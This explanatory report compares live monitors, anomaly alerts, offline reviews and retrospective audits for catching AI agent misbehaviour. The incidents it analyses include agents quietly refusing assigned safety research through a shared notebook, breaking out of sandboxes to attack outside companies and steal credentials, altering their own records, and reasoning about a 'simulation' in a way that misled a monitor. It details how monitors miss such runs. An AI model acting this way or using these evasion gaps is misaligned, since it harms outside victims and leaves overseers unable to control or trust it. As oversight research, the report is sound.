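Some misbehaviour is easier to see in files that agents share than in any one transcript. In an Anthropic experiment, several Claude agents looked for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. One agent was uneasy about helping data get past safety monitoring, so it decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones. It recorded this decision in a shared notebook, and later agents followed its example.

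The automated scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook, which showed that the refusal had spread. Mowshowitz considers this a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than of alignment. A reviewer who read a single transcript might have seen only an agent improving a known method.

The transcript may also leave out the agent's real reasons, especially if the developer graded the model's chain of thought during training. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to grading in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5 and 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.7. The true figures may be higher, since the company has repeatedly found new leaks after believing it had fixed nearly all of them. In tests where a monitor could read the reasoning, Mythos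 Preview was noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour. A reviewer therefore has to compare what an agent wrote with what it did.

### Gaps in the METR and Redwood data

METR and Redwood Research had unusually good but incomplete records of the OpenAI incident. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

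At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied the larger set for their third visit. Until that visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term in many messages, meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

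The copy of the message board came from one location on OpenAI's software server. OpenAI estimates that this location held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the server. The copy did not include files that agents exchanged through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR believes that these other channels carried a small minority of the messages.

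To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small parts missing, so they covered only a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on that second figure is about five percentage points.

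Part of the loss came from resets of the agents' containers. A reset could wipe recent activity from the transcript and return the agent to an earlier state, while the agent's messages stayed on the board. The test could find such gaps by comparing two records, but it could not detect an action that appeared in neither.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Without such estimates, the start of any misbehaviour in a 34-hour run is uncertain by up to 34 hours. That hardly matters when detection takes seven months, but it makes it impossible to tell whether a monitor reacted within 30 minutes.

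METR also found that some agents had altered small parts of their own records, affecting about 7 per cent of the transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the server. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board significantly, but cannot rule it out.

### Records that no longer exist

A retention rule sets a limit on how far back any search can go. Suppose that a company deletes transcripts after R days and searches all the remaining ones every T days. If T is longer than R, and misbehaviour is spread evenly over time, the share of bad episodes that disappear before any search is

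(T − R)/T

If the company keeps logs for 30 days and searches them every 90 days, it deletes the records of two-thirds of the bad episodes before anyone looks. It can avoid this by searching at least every 30 days, but it still can't recheck deleted logs when it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour.

Short retention also makes detection look faster than it is. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days will never find a 200-day-old incident in them, so its longest recorded latency will be 30 days at most. If Anthropic had applied this rule to its evaluations, it would have lost the transcripts from January and April before its search began, and would have known less about what its models had done. It might still have found the June incident, at a latency of 24 to 30 days, and its record would have looked much better.

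### What a usable record contains

A reviewer needs enough information to establish what happened, when it happened and which other runs were involved.

| What to keep | What it allows a reviewer to do | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call and its full result | Reconstruct what the agent did | Anthropic's unmonitored sub-agents |
| Network logs that the agent cannot reach | Find outside connections that the transcript leaves out | OpenAI's incomplete transcripts |
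| A reliable time for every action | Calculate latency and put events in order | OpenAI's transcripts, which had only start and end times |
| Links to sub-agents, shared files and accounts | Follow behaviour from one run to another | Anthropic's notebook and OpenAI's message boards |
| A stated retention period and a list of what the records cover | Judge what a negative search result means | Anthropic's first search |

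Before an agent starts, the software that launches it can record the task, the settings and the time. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends writing this to a log that accepts new entries but no changes. Such a log would have shown that somebody had started agents without permission checks, even if nothing else had been recorded.

Investigators with two independent records can also estimate how much is missing. If a network log shows 200 outside connections and the transcripts contain 180 of them, the transcripts are about 90 per cent complete for such connections. If the reverse comparison shows that the network log misses 5 per cent, and the gaps in the two records are unrelated, about 0.5 per cent of connections are missing from both. This estimate is too low if one fault can stop both logs or an agent has access to both.

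Investigators may also need the model and its environment to explain an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Anthropic needed the model to replay the Mythos 5 run, and the replays changed its view of the incident. METR could not query the main model in the OpenAI incident because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. That was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, and the encrypted copy might still allow later tests.

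Anthropic says it aims to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them. In April, it had already listed the coverage of its internal monitoring as something to improve. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to meeting all of its goals in this area.

### Storage and privacy

Storing the text is cheap compared with searching it. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts take up an estimated 221 terabytes, which would cost about $53,000 a year to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month. That is 2 per cent of the estimated $2.7 million cost of one staged search of the same archive.

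Copies of the agents' working environments take up far more space. A 10-gigabyte copy for each of the 481 million runs would cost about $96 million a month at the same price. A developer can avoid most of this cost by keeping one copy of each environment's starting state and saving the final state only for runs a monitor has flagged.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit retention, especially when the transcripts contain people's conversations. Anthropic could check its contractors' conversations only because it had kept them, which meant storing what about 50,000 people had written. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for customers who had chosen to have nothing kept. The company wants to find attacks that look harmless in any single request, and says it has caught several only by comparing many requests over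 time. The blogger accepts the security argument but expects some heavily regulated customers to leave.

Transcripts of test runs in a sealed environment should contain little personal information, so there is less reason to delete them early. But when an agent breaks out, its transcript may include any data it took. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and other agents collected working passwords. A developer that keeps such transcripts is storing stolen data, so it has to restrict access to them and tell the victims which credentials to replace.

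A developer can also keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could delete the text of customers' conversations after 30 days but keep a bare log of times, accounts and contacted addresses for a year or more. The log would contain some personal information, and it would not record why an agent made a connection. But the developer could use it to discover, many months later, that a supposedly sealed environment had contacted an outside system.

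## The three methods tested on the same incidents

Anthropic has run several of its monitors on transcripts of its own incidents, and OpenAI has estimated what its current monitoring would have done during the Hugging Face intrusion. Both companies conclude that live monitoring would have caught the behaviour. Anthropic's offline monitor did worse and almost entirely missed the run that worries the company most, because the agent's written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. Nobody has published a similar test of anomaly alerts, so the evidence on them comes from what happened during the incidents.

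### Anthropic's replay

Anthropic replayed three transcripts in September 2026: the Mythos 5 run that published a malicious package, an Opus 4.7 run that attacked a real company, and the research model's run. It did not replay the January incident. In a replay, researchers run the monitor on each recorded action and count how many it would have blocked or flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
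|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors | Caught, no rate given | Caught, no rate given | Caught, no rate given |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged, no rate given |
| Offline monitor without the chain of thought | About 50% of actions | No result given | Nothing flagged |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |

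An agent can try something else after auto mode blocks an action, so the researchers also let the models continue from some of the blocked actions. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. It made only simple changes, so Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped it. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to scouting. The research model rarely continued an attack after being blocked, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that the model might still have done harm.

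Anthropic suggests that auto mode did badly on the research model because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag task. The monitor has instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and it had no list of permitted targets to show that these ones belonged to strangers.

A low refusal rate can still end a run if the refusals add up. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each action has the same independent chance p of refusal, the expected number of actions until three refusals in a row is

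(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³)

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model, whose whole run had only 1,329. But at a refusal rate of 7 per cent, the research model would reach 20 refusals after about 286 actions, so auto mode might have ended this run too, though Anthropic does not claim that it would. In practice, refusals tend to cluster, and the model began breaking into other systems at action 772. If most of the refusals came after that point, the 20-refusal limit would have cut the attack short but not prevented it.

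### Why the cyber classifiers' success says little

Anthropic tested three versions of its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in its products. All three fired on every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, but they did so while processing the system prompt and the instructions, before the model had attacked anyone. Anthropic thinks they fired because the instructions describe an attack exercise.

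A classifier that reacts to the instructions would flag almost every hacking evaluation. If it had flagged all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, it would have caught all six break-ins found there. Its recall would have been 100 per cent, but its precision would have been about 0.004 per cent, so staff would still not have known which runs to read.

Judging only the actions does not solve the problem. The classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet, when it was attacking its practice target as it was supposed to. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have stopped the evaluation before the break-ins could happen.

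The result supports a narrower conclusion, which Anthropic also draws, that such an attack would be very hard to carry out through the company's public products. OpenAI reports much the same about its own products, saying their safeguards would have flagged the models' output in the hacking evaluation as unsafe. Neither result shows that a filter can distinguish an attack on a stranger's system from an attack on a practice machine. To show that, the companies would have to compare how often the filter fires before and after the agent leaves the exercise, and neither has published such a comparison.

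### When the chain of thought misleads the monitor

In Anthropic's offline monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 first reads the transcript, and a filter then selects what to pass on. The monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it is also supposed to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

On the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share rose to about 50 per cent. In the chain of thought, the agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor had concluded that the activity was permitted.

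Flagging one per cent of the run's 1,881 actions produces about 19 flags, but Anthropic says the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Nineteen flags scattered through a long hacking run are easy to mistake for false alarms, whereas more than 900 would be hard to ignore.

The research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged this run only when it could read the chain of thought. Anthropic thinks the actions alone may not have shown that anybody was harmed. The monitor probably succeeded only because the model noticed the harm and wrote it down. The model recognised a real company at action 1,238, 466 actions after it began breaking into its neighbours' systems, so even running live, this monitor would probably have flagged the run too late to protect the victim.

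OpenAI found earlier that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In these results, that was true for the research model but not for Mythos 5. A developer could apply the monitor to each run twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and investigate any run that either version flags. This would probably have caught all three runs. It would cost up to twice as much, and the false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates.

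AI reviewers can also be too lenient in a retrospective audit. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* quotes a footnote from METR's report. The footnote describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reviewer to check, and it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR has no specific evidence that either reviewer was deliberately lenient.

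The second reviewer had much the same blind spot as the first, so it weakened the finding instead of correcting it. Another commenter points out that staff who handle alerts for hundreds of agents will mostly read summaries written by models. If those summaries are too favourable, a correct alert can reach the right person and still not lead to action.

Anthropic plans to make its offline monitor more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it runs an additional offline classifier on internal use, with instructions aimed at incidents of this kind.

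### OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is an estimate, because the monitors did not run on the evaluations involved.

The company does not say which of several possible actions in its chronology would have triggered the page. The last column assumes that the monitor flags the action immediately and that staff meet OpenAI's 30-minute targets for notification and response.

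| Possible trigger | Time (UTC) | Time until Hugging Face's first secrets leaked | Time left after a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access | 8 July, 00:06 | 76 h 32 min | 75 h 32 min |
| Agents start a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 60 h 37 min | 59 h 37 min |
| Agents run code in a customer's program on Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 h 8 min | 43 h 8 min |
| Agents find 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 18 h 57 min | 17 h 57 min |
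| An agent prepares the malicious dataset | 11 July, 03:12 | 1 h 26 min | 26 min |

If the breach means the first leak of secrets, at 04:38 on 11 July, the monitor could have given more than a day's warning only by reacting to something that happened before the agents found the credentials. If it means the first command on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07 that day, the monitor could also have reacted to the discovery of the credentials. Either way, staff would have had ample time to pause the runs.

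The claim does not cover the agents' first outside victim. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents ran code in the program on Modal 32 hours and 24 minutes after they regained internet access. A page that came more than a day before the Hugging Face breach could still have come after the agents ran that code.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks Codex's riskier actions, on a set of runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged.

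No outsider has confirmed any of the claims in OpenAI's report. METR says that checking them was outside the scope of its investigation, and that its investigators did not see the report before publication.

### How much time there was before the harm

In the Hugging Face intrusion, defenders had about 76 hours between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak of secrets. In the case of the malicious package, they had much less time once it was public. It was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it in that time.

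There was a longer opportunity before publication. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30, settled on its plan by action 69 and began publishing at about action 1,395. Each of Anthropic's runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, 7 to 25 hours passed between first internet access and publication. The model began collecting credentials and using them against a real company about 60 actions after it started publishing, or 20 minutes to a little over an hour later at the same pace.

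The next table compares these periods with the speed of each method, assuming that the method detects the misbehaviour. The anomaly alert fires at the first outside connection, and staff then take as long as OpenAI's staff did on 19 July. The offline reviews need a day and a half for processing and escalation, as in the earlier example of periodic review.

| Method | Hugging Face: 76 hours before the first leak | Package: 7 to 25 hours before publication | Package: under an hour online |
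|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitor that blocks | Fast enough | Fast enough | Can stop the upload itself |
| Live monitor with a one-hour response | Fast enough | Fast enough | Too slow |
| Anomaly alert with a 5½-hour response | Fast enough | Fast enough, perhaps narrowly | Too slow |
| Daily offline review | Fast enough, with at least 16 hours to spare | Too slow | Too slow |
| Weekly offline review | In time about one week in four | Too slow | Too slow |
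| Retrospective audit | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

A daily review has an average latency of two days, so it would have been enough to protect Hugging Face but probably not the customer on Modal. Reviewing more often would not help much unless processing and escalation also became faster. Those two steps take a day and a half, which is longer than the whole period before the package was published.

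An anomaly alert could have been as useful as a live monitor in both cases, because neither environment was supposed to have open access to the internet. At OpenAI, the agents' first failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server came at 12:56 on 6 July, almost 112 hours before the first leak. A simple rule that alerted staff to those attempts would have given them more warning than any trigger in OpenAI's chronology after that date. The rule would have had to distinguish the attempts from legitimate package downloads through the same server.

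PyPI's automatic removal was the fastest defence once the package was online. It did not depend on information about the agent or its transcript, but it came too late to protect the security company, whose scanner had already leaked the company's credentials.

### How much weight the tests can bear

Anthropic's replay covers several thousand actions but only three transcripts, and actions within one run are not independent. A monitor that catches only half of such runs would still catch all three one time in eight. These incidents are therefore too few to support the word "reliably", and Anthropic has published no further results for its blocking monitors.

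The new systems probably also look better on these incidents than they would on future ones, because these incidents helped to shape them. A future agent may misbehave in a way that neither company has thought to look for. Anthropic built its escape classifier after the July incidents to react to, among other things, unexpected internet access, which all three runs had. In the Mythos 5 run, it could have fired as early as action 30, before the agent had harmed anybody. OpenAI likewise tuned its monitor using what it learned from the Hugging Face incident.

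The older monitors provide a fairer test because Anthropic did not build them for these failures. Auto mode and the offline monitor each did well on two of the three runs, but they failed on different ones. The published rates of 1 and 7 per cent are more credible because Anthropic had reason to prefer better results. OpenAI has not published a miss rate for its monitoring on the incident, so outsiders have less to judge it by.

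All the replayed transcripts contained a serious incident, so they cannot be used to measure how often the monitors would interrupt a harmless evaluation. The companies could measure this by running the same monitors on a few thousand ordinary capture-the-flag runs. Outsiders can already test the monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released. METR, which has access to the other transcripts for its investigation, could test the monitors on those.

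### The methods compared

The table combines these results with the measurements and estimates from earlier sections. The figures come from different settings, so they show rough differences between the methods and not a precise ranking.

| | Live monitor | Anomaly alert | Offline monitor | Retrospective audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Moments if it blocks, about an hour if staff have to respond | Minutes to days for the alert, then 5½ hours to more than a week before OpenAI stopped the activity | 30 minutes to about a week | 24 to 242 days in Anthropic's incidents |
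| Coverage | Only runs where it is switched on, which excluded the 2026 evaluations | Any activity that reaches the monitored networks and accounts, even without a transcript | From 0.2% to 100% of tool use at Anthropic before mid-July, depending on the type of activity | Any transcript that still exists and that somebody includes |
| False alarms | 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary coding, far more in hacking tests | Often many, and hard to interpret | About 260 for each real case in the worked example with one judge | Many at first: 9.2 million transcripts flagged in a search that found seven bad runs |
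| Cost | About 20% of the computing it monitors at OpenAI | No published figure, but it can use existing security tools | About 24 cents for a strong model to read a transcript | About $2.7 million for an archive of 481 million transcripts |
| What it finds best | Single dangerous actions and attempts to leave the sandbox | Network scans, new accounts and unusual use of credentials | Misbehaviour that shows in the reasoning or over a whole run | Old cases, new kinds of misbehaviour and links between runs |

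OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports an average computing overhead of 20 per cent for the live monitor, though this varies widely between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to a series of more powerful automated investigators, which read the reasoning, the tool actions and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all tool use by its Astra models.

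Investigating an incident afterwards can also be expensive. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's investigation of the hack used $4 million to $15 million of computing. If live monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of running a model, the same money would pay to monitor $20 million to $75 million of model use. That is probably more than one set of hacking evaluations uses but a small part of what a leading AI company runs in a year. Monitoring everything would therefore cost more than an occasional investigation, and the case for it depends mainly on the harm it prevents.

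A developer can reduce that cost by matching the method to the risk. A monitor that blocks actions is justified for hacking evaluations, because they are a small share of agent activity and an agent in one can attack an outside party within hours. For ordinary internal work, where most mistakes are reversible, a daily offline review may be enough if staff act on its findings promptly.
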